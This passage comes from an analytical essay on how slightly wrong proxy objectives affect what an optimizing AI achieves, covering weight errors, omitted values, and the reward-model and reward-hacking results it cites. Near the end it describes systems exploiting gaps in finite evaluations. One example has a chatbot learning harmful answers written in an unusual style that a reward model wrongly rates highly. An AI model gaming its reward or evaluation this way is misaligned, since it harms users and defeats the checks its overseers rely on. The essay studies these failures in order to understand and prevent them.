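This extension can give a guarantee where the 2ε bound gives none. Let U = −x as before, let x be any number from 0 upwards, and let the proxy be V = −x + θ√x with θ = 0.01. The gap between U and V is θ√x, which grows without limit, so the uniform error is infinite. When x is 100 million, for example, the gap is 100. But the true harm grows faster than the proxy's error, so choices with high proxy scores all lie near zero. The proxy is highest at x = θ²/4 = 0.000025, where the true loss is also 0.000025.

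The proxy V = −x + θx² fails the condition because extreme choices get arbitrarily high scores for every positive θ. These choices score very badly under the true objective, but the condition requires them to score badly under every nearby proxy too.

It also isn't enough for each proxy, taken separately, to have its high-scoring choices within some bounded region. *Berge's Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, 2012) mentions a known counterexample. In a simpler one, the true objective is −x for x ≥ 0, and the proxy is the same except for a narrow peak of height 1 at x = 1/θ. As θ shrinks, the peak moves further out, and for any fixed x the proxy eventually becomes exactly right. But the system always chooses the peak, so it loses 100 when θ is 0.01 and 1,000 when θ is 0.001.

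The main theorem of the 2012 paper covers half of the continuity result by showing that a small change in the parameter can't suddenly raise the best achievable score. The paper also has a theorem about the set of best choices, but it requires stricter conditions than the 2013 paper does. The 2013 paper also corrects a gap in the earlier work that affects some unusual spaces. The gap doesn't matter here, because it doesn't affect any space in which the uniform error serves as a distance.

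### Errors in the objective and the options together

A real planner may be slightly wrong about both what is valuable and what is possible. In *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026) consider a sequence of approximate objectives and a sequence of approximate feasible sets. They ask when the resulting best values and best choices approach the correct ones as both kinds of error shrink.

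Their strongest result uses *continuous convergence*. A sequence of objectives V₁, V₂, … converges continuously to U if Vₖ(xₖ) approaches U(x) whenever the choices xₖ approach x. On a compact set, this is equivalent to U being continuous and the uniform error shrinking to zero. Similarly, feasible sets converge continuously if, whenever a sequence of situations approaches some situation, the approximate feasible sets approach the correct one for that situation. If the objectives and feasible sets both converge in this way, any choice that the approximate best choices converge to is truly best. If the feasible sets also stay within a bounded region, the best values converge too.

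Without boundedness, the optimal values may not converge. If the approximate objective is |x|/k and x can be any number, the objectives converge continuously to zero as k grows, but for every k the score has no upper limit, so no best choice exists.

A shrinking uniform error also cannot replace continuous convergence when the objective is discontinuous. Cotrina and colleagues show this with an objective that assigns 1 to every rational number between 0 and 1 and 0 to every irrational number in that range. The approximate objectives are all identical to the true one, so the uniform error is zero. The choices 0.7, 0.70710 and 0.7071067 are all rational and therefore optimal, but continuing the sequence gives choices that converge to 1/√2, which is irrational and has value 0. The 2ε bound still holds because every choice in the sequence has the highest possible value, but Berge's conclusion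 that the limit is also optimal fails.

For feasible sets, it isn't enough for the approximation to become correct in each situation separately. In another of the paper's examples, situations run from 0 to 1 and a larger x is always better. The intended bound is x ≤ 1 in every situation, and the approximate bound is the same except for a narrow spike, where x can go as high as 2. In the hundredth approximation, the spike lies between situations 0.99 and 1 and peaks at 0.995. Later spikes are narrower and closer to 1. The bound eventually becomes exactly right in any fixed situation, so repeated checks of the same list of situations would eventually find no error. But every approximation still has a situation in which x can reach 2.

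Cotrina and colleagues also prove a weaker result for *graphical convergence*, which treats all the pairs of situation and feasible choice as a region and requires only that the regions approach the right shape. In the spike example, they approach a region with a vertical line up to 2 at situation 1, so the best value there is 2. The values stay at 2 along the top of the spike towards situation 1, but they stay at 1 along its left edge. Graphical convergence and boundedness together guarantee that the values converge to the right one along at least one such path, but a planner may be following a different path.

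The paper applies the continuous-convergence results to plans with a fixed number of steps. Small errors in the reward for each step, and in which states each step can reach, do little harm in the limit, provided the reachable states stay bounded at every step. Like Berge's original theorem, this result gives no rate of convergence.

The results are less reassuring when several systems each optimize their own objective. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no system can do better by changing only its own choice. Cotrina and colleagues prove that if the approximate objectives and feasible sets converge continuously to the exact ones, any combination that the approximate equilibria converge to is an equilibrium of the exact game. But some equilibria of the exact game may have no approximate equilibria near them.

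A small error in the objectives can eliminate the good equilibrium. Suppose two systems each decide how much to help the other, from 0 to 1, and the true objective of each is simply the help it receives. Neither system's objective depends on how much it gives, so full help on both sides is an equilibrium, worth 1 to each. Suppose each proxy wrongly subtracts 0.001 per unit of help given. The only equilibrium left is no help at all, worth 0 to each. Each proxy is within 0.001 of the true objective everywhere, and neither system could have done better by its own true objective, given what the other did. The example depends on an exact tie. If the true objectives had added 0.002 per unit of help given, the same error would not have changed the equilibrium.

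## Slightly wrong weights on things that are all included

Grace asked what a slight but catastrophic error would look like and suggested, among other examples, valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. A proxy with that error includes everything of value but trades some things off at the wrong rate. The continuity argument is strongest for such errors, which often reduce value by far less than the 2ε bound allows.

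### Joy and satisfaction

Suppose a system divides one unit of resources between joy and satisfaction, spending x on joy and y on satisfaction, so x + y = 1. The true value of the result is U = √(xy), which means joy and satisfaction matter equally and neither is worth anything without the other. The best division is half and half, which gives U = 0.5.

The proxy is V = xʷy¹⁻ʷ, where w is the weight on joy. It equals U when w = 0.5. V is highest at x = w, so a system with w = 0.45 puts 45% of its resources into joy. The true value U is then √(w(1 − w)), and the loss as a fraction of the best value is 1 − 2√(w(1 − w)).

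| Weight on joy (w) | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.497 | 0.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.490 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.433 | 13% |
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 80% |

At w = 0.40, joy has only two thirds of the weight that satisfaction has, and the system still achieves 98% of the possible value. At w = 0.01, joy has a fiftieth of its proper weight, which is no longer a slight error, but the system still achieves a fifth of the possible value. It loses everything only when a weight is exactly zero, which means the objective omits joy or satisfaction entirely.

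The 2ε bound is much more pessimistic. With w = 0.45, the uniform error is about 0.035, so the bound allows a loss of 0.07, or 14% of the best value, while the actual loss is 0.5%. The gap between U and V is largest when joy gets about 8% of the resources, which is far from the allocation the system chooses.

People value far more than two things, but in this model many small errors don't add up to a larger loss. If ten equally important things multiply together in the same way, and the proxy makes five of the weights 20% too high and the other five 20% too low, the loss is 2%. That is the same loss as when the proxy gives two equally important things weights of 0.6 and 0.4. One large error also does less damage in a longer list. If one of the ten things gets a tenth of its proper weight and the others share the remainder equally, the loss is 13%. With only two things, the loss from the same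 mistake would be 56%.

### Why the loss is so small

U is flat at its peak, x = 0.5, so a small step away lowers it very little. If w misses 0.5 by e, the loss is roughly 2e², which is 0.5% for an error of 0.05 and 2% for an error of 0.10. Economists call this a second-order loss because it grows with the square of the error, whereas a first-order loss would grow in proportion to the error.

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made the idea well known in economics in 1985. They argued that when people's choices fall slightly short of the best, their own loss is only second order, but the effect on the wider economy can be first order. Something similar can happen to people who share an AI system. If w = 0.55, U falls by only 0.5%, but anyone who cares only about satisfaction gets 10% less of what they want.

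The joy example is a case of a more general result. Suppose the feasible set is convex and U is *m-strongly concave*, meaning that along any straight line its slope falls by at least m for each unit of distance. Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that the best choice under such an objective moves continuously as the objective changes. If the gradients of U and V (their slopes in every direction) differ by at most δ, the system's choice c lies within δ/m of the best choice b, and regret is at most δ²/(2m).

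1. If c is in the interior of the feasible set, V is flat there, so the slope of U at c in the direction of b is at most δ.
2. On the way from c to b, that slope falls by at least m per unit of distance. It can't fall below zero before reaching b, because b is the highest point on the line. So b is at most δ/m away.
3. The climb from c to b therefore has a slope that starts at no more than δ and shrinks to zero within a distance of δ/m. The height gained is at most the area of a triangle with those sides, δ²/(2m).

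If c is on the edge of the feasible set, V may not be flat there, but it can't slope upwards towards b, so the rest of the proof still works.

The proof uses the gap between the gradients at c only. In the joy example, m is 2 and the slope of U at x = 0.45 is about 0.1005, so the loss is at most 0.00253. The actual loss is 0.00251.

This guarantee can still hold as the feasible set grows, even if the uniform error grows without limit, as long as δ stays small and m doesn't shrink.

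### When value is a weighted sum

The guarantee weakens as m shrinks, and it disappears when U is a plain weighted sum, because m is then zero. Let the true value be 0.51x + 0.49y, again with x + y = 1. The best choice is to spend everything on joy, which is worth 0.51. If the proxy swaps the two weights, the system spends everything on satisfaction, which is worth 0.49, about 4% less than the best value. Moving the same 0.02 of weight in the √(xy) example would lose only 0.08%.

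The loss here is first order in the error, because the gap between the two weights sets the size of both. But most errors of this size would cause no loss. If the true weights were 0.8 for joy and 0.2 for the other good, the system would still choose joy unless the proxy moved more than 0.3 of the weight away from it.

Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that small errors in the weights cause a second-order loss on average. They study linear objectives over feasible sets with flat sides and corners, when the true weights vary smoothly. An error of size ε in the weights changes the choice only if two corners are within about ε of a tie. The share of such cases and the loss in each are both proportional to ε, so the average loss is proportional to ε².

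Suppose, for example, that the true weight on joy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the proxy always sets it 0.05 too low. The system chooses wrongly only when the true weight is between 0.50 and 0.55. This happens in 5% of cases and loses 0.05 on average, so the expected loss is 0.0025. That is a third of one percent of the best choice's average value, 0.75. In simulations with a triangle, a pentagon and a cube as feasible sets, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues found that doubling a small error roughly quadrupled the average regret. The pattern weakened as the errors grew.

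In practice, accuracy matters most where different choices are nearly tied. In a simulation of battery trading on electricity markets, concentrating a fixed forecasting budget on the uncertainties most likely to change the decision reduced regret by 30.8% compared with spreading it evenly.

An average is less reassuring if a system settles the long-run future in a single decision. Even then, slightly wrong weights in a linear objective can reverse the choice between two options only if the difference in their true value is small compared with the amounts of each thing they contain.

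### Rewarding a means as an end

Those amounts can make a modest weight error disastrous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a system that moves among three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the stepping stone −1, and the goal a large reward. The system can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely, but after reaching the goal it goes straight back to the common state, which takes a long time to leave. The true objective is the average reward per step.

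Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the common state takes 100 steps to leave on average. The best policy is to keep repeating the loop, which takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 instead of −1. The loop then earns 105 in 102 steps under the proxy, or 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. So the system stays there forever and gets a true average of −1 per step, the worst possible. A proxy reward of 1 would have been enough to cause this.

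An error of 6 is large here, even though the reward is 100. The system can spend only about one step in 102 at the goal, so every average reward it could achieve lies between −1 and 0.97, a range one third as wide as the error.

Marklund and colleagues think that learning from people's choices tends to produce this kind of error, because people often choose things for their consequences. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, though she may dislike their taste. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

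Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this for a common method of learning rewards from comparisons. If people take future rewards into account when they compare single steps, then with unlimited data the method learns how promising each state is, counting the rewards it can lead to, and treats that as the state's own reward. In the three-state example, a system trained this way stays on the stepping stone if the goal's reward is large enough. The theorem about this bad outcome covers only that example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unpleasant but promising state is easy to stay in.

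### Caring about everything is not enough

Cross and colleagues call a proxy a *tradeoff proxy* if it increases with everything people value, whatever the exact rates. They work out how badly such a proxy can go wrong, which depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes in which no valued attribute can rise without another falling.

Their theorem assumes that the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, and that the true objective and the proxy are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. For any level of true value below the best achievable, some tradeoff proxy pushes true value down to that level or lower, as optimization becomes ever stronger, if and only if some point on the frontier is worth that little. The frontier here includes points that the system can approach but never reach. The proof constructs, for any point on the frontier, an increasing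 function that is highest exactly there. So a proxy that rewards every valued attribute may still select the frontier point that people like least.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and has learned to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. There is a tradeoff proxy for which the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though raising satisfaction without reducing the number of meals would always increase the score.

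This can happen even when the proxy weights joy and satisfaction almost equally, as it should. Suppose the true value U is √(xy) as before, and the proxy V is 0.51x + 0.49y. The system spends everything on joy, so the true value is 0. (The theorem needs U to increase strictly even when x or y is zero, which √(xy) does not. Adding 0.001(x + y) to U fixes that and leaves a true value of 0.001.) Yet while joy gets between 40% and 60% of the resources, U and V never differ by more than about 0.012. The mistake is that V adds joy and satisfaction where U multiplies them, so enough joy can make up for having no satisfaction.

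This is one possible answer to Grace's request for an example of a slight error that would be catastrophic. She could fairly reply that the error isn't slight, since the proxy gives 0.51 to an outcome worth nothing. But someone who compared the two objectives only on fairly balanced outcomes would hardly notice the difference.

The theorem also shows that a system that maximizes a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the frontier, so it never passes up an outcome that is better in every respect. Its result is worth at least as much as the worst point on the frontier, and people can sometimes raise that minimum by restricting the system's options. For example, if joy and satisfaction must each get at least a quarter of the resources, no tradeoff proxy can lose more than 13%, whatever its weights. If each must get at least a tenth, the limit is 40%.

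The worst point on the frontier is also usually not the worst feasible outcome. In the restaurant, serving nobody would be worse than serving many bad meals. Cross and colleagues prove that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if every other feasible outcome is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one other. They call this "possible, but not terribly natural".

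### What a limit on the weight error restores

A proxy that gives satisfaction a millionth of its proper weight still counts as a tradeoff proxy, but a limit on the weight error rules it out. In the √(xy) example, the loss is at most about 2% if w stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

Weighted sums have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the feasible set. Suppose U is a weighted sum of components that are never negative, and V adds up the same components with each weight wrong by at most a fraction r. Then V(x) is between (1 − r)U(x) and (1 + r)U(x). The proof of the 2ε bound, with multiplication in place of addition, shows that a system maximizing V achieves at least (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the best possible value of U. If every weight is within 10% of the truth, the result is worth at least about 82% of the best, and if every weight is within 1%, at least 98%. Adding components or available outcomes doesn't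 weaken this bound, because V's error on any outcome is at most a fraction r of that outcome's true value.

The guarantee requires the components themselves to be right. It therefore doesn't cover the proxy that added joy and satisfaction when it should have multiplied them, or the stepping stone case, where the proxy had the wrong sign.

When outcomes can include bad things, slightly wrong weights can also make a proxy favor a world with negative value, even if every weight has the right sign. Suppose value is happiness minus suffering, and the system can bring about one of two worlds. The first has 10 units of happiness and no suffering, so it is worth 10. The second has 1,000 units of happiness and 1,050 of suffering, so it is worth −50. A proxy that gives suffering 10% too little weight scores the second world at 1,000 − 945 = 55 and ranks it above the first. If the second world were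 ten times as large, it would be worth −500 and the proxy would score it at 550.

A defender of the continuity argument could answer that a system able to create 1,000 units of happiness could probably do so without the suffering, and that this outcome would also score higher on the proxy. This seems right when the good is easy to produce without the bad. When it isn't, a small percentage error in the weight on suffering can decide whether the outcome is good or bad.

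Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, offer some early experimental evidence on weight errors. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the proxies included the right considerations but gave too little weight to one of them, such as lane changes or public health. As the networks got larger, true reward fell for only one of these four, the one that penalized lane changes too little. The other five proxies measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in too narrow an area, and true reward fell for four of them.

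We would expect this if Grace's argument is right, although nine hand-made proxies are a small sample. One of the three milder results also depended on how Pan and colleagues increased optimization. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

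## Leaving one valued thing out of the objective

In the joy and satisfaction example, the system lost everything only when one of the weights was exactly zero. Leaving something out of the proxy sets its weight to exactly zero. The size of the loss depends at least as much on how the omitted thing combines with everything else as on its weight, so omitting something minor can cause a large loss even if its correct weight is only, say, 0.01.

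### One omission under three true objectives

Suppose a system divides one unit of resources between x and y, so x + y = 1. The true objective gives y a weight of 0.01, and the proxy is x alone, so the system sets y = 0.

| True objective U | Best share for y | Best value | Value at y = 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰·⁹⁹ · y⁰·⁰¹ | 1% | 0.946 | 0 | everything |
| 0.99√x + 0.01√y | 0.01% | 0.99005 | 0.99 | 0.005% |
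| 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y | 1% | −0.056 | −∞ | no bound |

In the square-root form, y's contribution is added to x's, so losing y reduces the total value by no more than y contributed, which is never more than 0.01. The actual loss is far smaller because the best division gives y very little. In the product form, x is worth nothing without y. Yudkowsky's boredom example has this structure, since no number of replays makes up for the missing novelty.

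The logarithmic form is the logarithm of the product form, so the two rank all outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how much lower bad outcomes score, which matters when the system takes risks. A 1% chance of y = 0 lowers the expected value of the product by about 1%, but it makes the expected value of the logarithm minus infinity.

### Close at every point, but not uniformly close

Let a be the weight on y, so the product form is U = x¹⁻ᵃyᵃ. As a shrinks, U approaches the proxy x at every division where y is above zero. The table shows the gap between U and x.

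| Share for y | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.749 | 0.129 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system chooses the outcome at y = 0, where the gap stays at 1 however small a gets. At each point where y is above zero, the gap shrinks to zero as a does, so U converges to x *pointwise* there. The 2ε bound requires the largest gap to be small, and here it is always 1.

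Berge's theorem doesn't help either, because it requires the score to be continuous in the choice and the parameter together. When a is zero, yᵃ equals 1 for every positive y, and when y is zero, yᵃ equals 0 for every positive a, so yᵃ has no single limit as y and a both approach zero.

However, the product form loses everything only if y gets exactly nothing. Suppose the proxy gave y a weight of 0.000001, which is ten thousand times too small. The system would then give y a millionth of the resources and still achieve 92% of the best value. The loss is this small only because y's true weight is small. If x and y matter equally, as in √(xy), giving y a millionth of the resources achieves only 0.2% of the best value.

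### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) is the best-known formal treatment of omission. In its model, L numbers called attributes describe the state of the world. The true objective U is continuous and rises strictly with each attribute. A human, the *principal*, gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then gradually changes the world to push the proxy towards its highest achievable value.

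All the attributes share resources. A cost function also rises strictly with each attribute and must stay below a limit, so lowering any attribute makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a lower bound.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, so U is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy attributes, U first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Someone who saw only the rise would conclude that the proxy worked well.

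Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state of the world settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

This need not be a disaster, but the paper's main theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of true value, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much must be compact, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction either violates the resource constraint or is very bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, optimization eventually drives true value to or below any level you name, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

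*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates this with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is U = x + y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the system maximizes a proxy that counts only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the system ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness ends only 0.07 higher, at 4.32, and total utility is about −95.7.

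The condition holds in many cases with diminishing returns. Three assumptions are together sufficient. Value and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute grows, the value gained per unit of resources spent on it never increases and shrinks towards zero. Raising an attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

### Low-impact robots and updated proxies

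Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to avoid the harm, such as having the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as U does when the omitted ones stay fixed, any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4. With beauty fixed at 2, the robot can raise happiness to 4, for a total of 6. This is below the best possible total, 6.64, but above the 4.25 it would reach by sacrificing beauty.

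A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out in the published reviews (2020) that holding things constant can itself be undesirable. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, for example, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back.

Another approach is for people to update the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain on the proxy, because it could do so before anybody reacts. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is then to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which doesn't waste resources and lowers omitted attributes only as far as the proxy gain requires. They also assume that U is concave and the cost function is convex.

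People then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of resources. With happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, a unit of resources adds about 0.36 to beauty but 0.09 to happiness, so the proxy should be beauty. For small enough changes, any gain on this proxy raises true value. People have to stop or change the proxy before beauty goes far past 3.32, or the robot will sacrifice happiness instead. Repeating the process keeps improving the world as long as the robot moves slowly relative to the updates and doesn't resist them.

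Combining the two approaches works best. If each new proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources, and the robot holds everything else fixed, the world converges to the best achievable state.

The same referee objected that picking the right attributes requires knowing U, and that people who knew U could simply give it to the robot. Neth adds that people use proxies because some things are hard to measure, while this method eventually requires measuring all of them. These objections are strong but perhaps not decisive, because people can often tell what is most lacking at the moment without being able to describe everything they value, though this doesn't help with an omission nobody has noticed.

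### How plausible are the conditions?

Another NeurIPS referee thought that the result depends heavily on the assumptions that value and cost rise strictly with every attribute. The referee paraphrased the main theorem as close to the claim that going arbitrarily far can be arbitrarily bad unless it can't. This is a little harsh, because although most of the badness is already in the compactness condition, the theorem adds that optimizing an incomplete proxy will actually take the world to those bad states.

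Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the harm also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The example of happiness and beauty meets the condition, but if both start at 2 and neither can fall below 0, optimizing happiness alone raises their total from 4 to 4.25.

This condition is too strong because it rules out any true objective with a lowest possible value. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of feasible states worth at least 0 includes every feasible state. Ignoring the lower bounds, that set is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet transforming U to lie between 0 and 1, while preserving the order of outcomes, changes neither the best state nor the one the proxy selects. Similarly, of the product and logarithmic forms, only the logarithmic one is unbounded below.

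Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Optimizing the proxy then leads to a state that isn't one of the best achievable. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

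Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximizes its number of publications, for example, may gain from accepting slightly less significant papers. But if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so it applies even if nobody can say how much better one state is than another.

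These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, but they settle less of the dispute over continuity because they establish only that there is some loss, not how large it is. The square-root form satisfies Minimal Balance, because its best division gives y a small share, yet the loss from omitting y is only 0.005%. It even satisfies Actual Balance if the system starts at the best division. Neth does define two measures of the loss, one relative to the best achievable state and one relative to the present, and recommends comparing the first with the cost of finding and maximizing the true objective. Grace could accept both conditions and still argue that the loss is usually small.

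Neth's results also concern where optimization eventually leads, and say nothing about how soon.

### When omission is cheap

Leaving a valued thing out of the objective does no harm if the system can't affect that thing. A chess program, for example, gives no weight to people's health, but its moves don't affect it.

The loss can also be small if the omitted thing doesn't compete for resources with anything in the proxy. If x and y had separate budgets, a system maximizing x would have no reason to reduce y, though it would have no reason to protect it either. Sometimes pursuing one thing helps the other. Economists call two tasks *substitutes* if more effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and *complements* if it makes it less costly, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. An employer who cares only about output may still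 look after the staff's health as long as healthy staff produce more, but that protection disappears once machines can do the work.

Omitting a valued thing also does little harm if other valued things can make up for the loss. In another of Neth's examples, U = x + 2y, the two attributes can't add up to more than 5, and the proxy is y. Omitting x doesn't lower the U achieved, because any resources spent on x would do twice as much good if spent on y.

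Finally, a floor may keep the omitted thing at a tolerable level. In the product form with a weight of 0.01 on y, guaranteeing y a thousandth of the resources limits the loss to 1.4%. But if x and y matter equally, the same floor still allows a loss of 94%. Setting a good floor requires knowing roughly how important the omitted thing is, and people can't set one for something they haven't thought of.

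Some of these protections weaken as a system becomes more capable, because it can affect more of the world and find uses for resources it previously left alone. A law that guarantees a floor protects people only while somebody can enforce it. But whether other goods can make up for a loss depends on what people value, which doesn't change just because the system becomes more capable.

### Do trained systems leave things out?

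Grace thinks values get left out because people write them down from memory, not because of training. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan for giving AI values in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, and that people kept his conclusion without updating it for deep learning.

But trained systems can omit things completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained networks to sort images into two classes. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to their answers. Larger networks, combinations of several networks and training on deliberately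 altered images all failed to change this. (The 2026 paper does report a way to find networks that pay attention to the photographs, by treating the top-ranked components of what a network learns as its most important features.)

The networks ignored the photograph because it added no information beyond what the simpler digit provided. A value could be left out for a similar reason. If every enjoyable day in the day-off software's records was also a varied one, the software could predict people's ratings perfectly from enjoyment alone. Leaving out variety would start to matter only when the software found a way to provide enjoyment without it.

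*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a theory of when a network will use a feature. It treats learning as compression, where the total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to encode the training labels using that model. A more complex feature is worth including only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the model. If a feature adds 1,000 bits to the model and saves 0.01 bits per example, the network should start using it after 100,000 examples. If the feature matters in only one example in 10,000 and saves one bit there, the threshold rises to 10 million. If it saves nothing, as with the photographs, the network should not start using it however much data it is trained on.

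Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a digit in an image was below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was more complex and more reliable, and small watermarks revealed the image's source. As the amount of data grew, the networks' choice of features changed in the way the theory predicted. This supports Grace's expectation that more data helps, because more data can move a network from a crude shortcut to the feature that matters. But the theory also predicts that still more data can lead a network to rely on clues like the watermarks, which may fail in new circumstances.

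Training on human writing before training on human feedback may make omission less likely. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses the conjecture that, for a language model with strong prior knowledge of human values, the intended behaviour will be the simplest explanation of people's feedback, even if some of the feedback is wrong. In support, it cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained by weaker ones corrected some of the weaker models' errors. A model that already has the concept of boredom needs far less evidence to include it in its objective than one that has to learn the concept. But having the concept doesn't guarantee that the objective gives it any weight, especially if the training signal is the same for outcomes with and without boredom.

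Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any real evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about, and prove that a system optimized under it will put too little effort into the others. They assume that each pair of interacting tools adds at least one new quality to check, so the problem may get worse as systems use more tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools involve at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluator who checks five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This calculation treats each quality as either covered or not, but a person's overall rating of a result can reflect many qualities at once.

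Wang and Huang's model is also less damaging to Grace's position than it may seem. It assumes that the evaluation determines a fraction λ of the system's priorities and the true objective determines the rest. A quality that the evaluation omits therefore keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the value of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one but weights it correctly. With λ = 0.5, the system spends 20% of its effort on the other quality and loses 5% of the achievable value. With λ = 0.9, it spends 1% and loses 23%. If the system gave the other quality no weight at all, it would lose 29%.

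The difference is much larger in the product example, where y has a true weight of 0.01. A system that keeps even a hundredth of that weight loses less than 4%, while one that keeps none loses everything. Wang and Huang say that λ could be estimated by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, but their theorem holds for any λ between 0 and 1, so it can't be used to predict how much weight will remain after training.

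## Small average error with a large error somewhere

The 2ε bound requires the proxy to be close to the true objective for every feasible outcome. Training aims for a weaker condition, a small average error over the training examples.

Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, with true values from 0 to 0.9. The proxy scores 999,999 of them correctly but gives a score of 1 to the worst outcome, which is worth 0. If all the outcomes are equally common in the data, the average error is one in a million. Someone who checked 10,000 outcomes at random would have a 99% chance of finding no mistake. The proxy would also almost always rank two random outcomes correctly, but a maximizer would always pick the worst outcome because the proxy scores it highest.

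### How small the average has to be

A small average error limits the error on each outcome, but the limit is loose for outcomes that rarely appear in the data. Let A be the average error, and suppose every outcome makes up at least a fraction q of the data. The chosen outcome c and the best outcome b together contribute at most A to the average, so their errors add up to at most A/q. Regret is never more than the sum of these errors, so it is also at most A/q.

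In the example, A and q are both one in a million, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error of at most one in ten million. For text, the required error is too small to achieve in practice. There are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000, so q is at most 10⁻⁴⁰, and the same guarantee would require an average error of at most 10⁻⁴¹.

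Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove results of this kind for reinforcement learning. They study a *reward model*, a proxy that a system learns from data about what people want, and ask which data make it safe to optimize. They call a data distribution safe if optimizing any reward model with average error below one limit on that distribution gives a policy with regret below another limit. If every transition (taking a given action in a given state) has positive probability in the data, a low enough limit on the average error makes the data safe. How low the limit must be depends on the probability of the rarest transition, and they show that this requirement can't be relaxed by much.

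In practice, developers train until the average error falls to a level they accept. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any such fixed level, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if the data rarely cover the behaviour of some policy with high regret. A reward model could then assign far too much reward to that behaviour while being right about everything else, and its average error would hardly increase.

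In a summary post with the same title, Lukas Fluri (2025) illustrates this with a chatbot. Its developers train a reward model to penalize answers to dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, and the training data will contain almost no examples of some, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could rate harmful answers in that style highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the chatbot could learn to give them.

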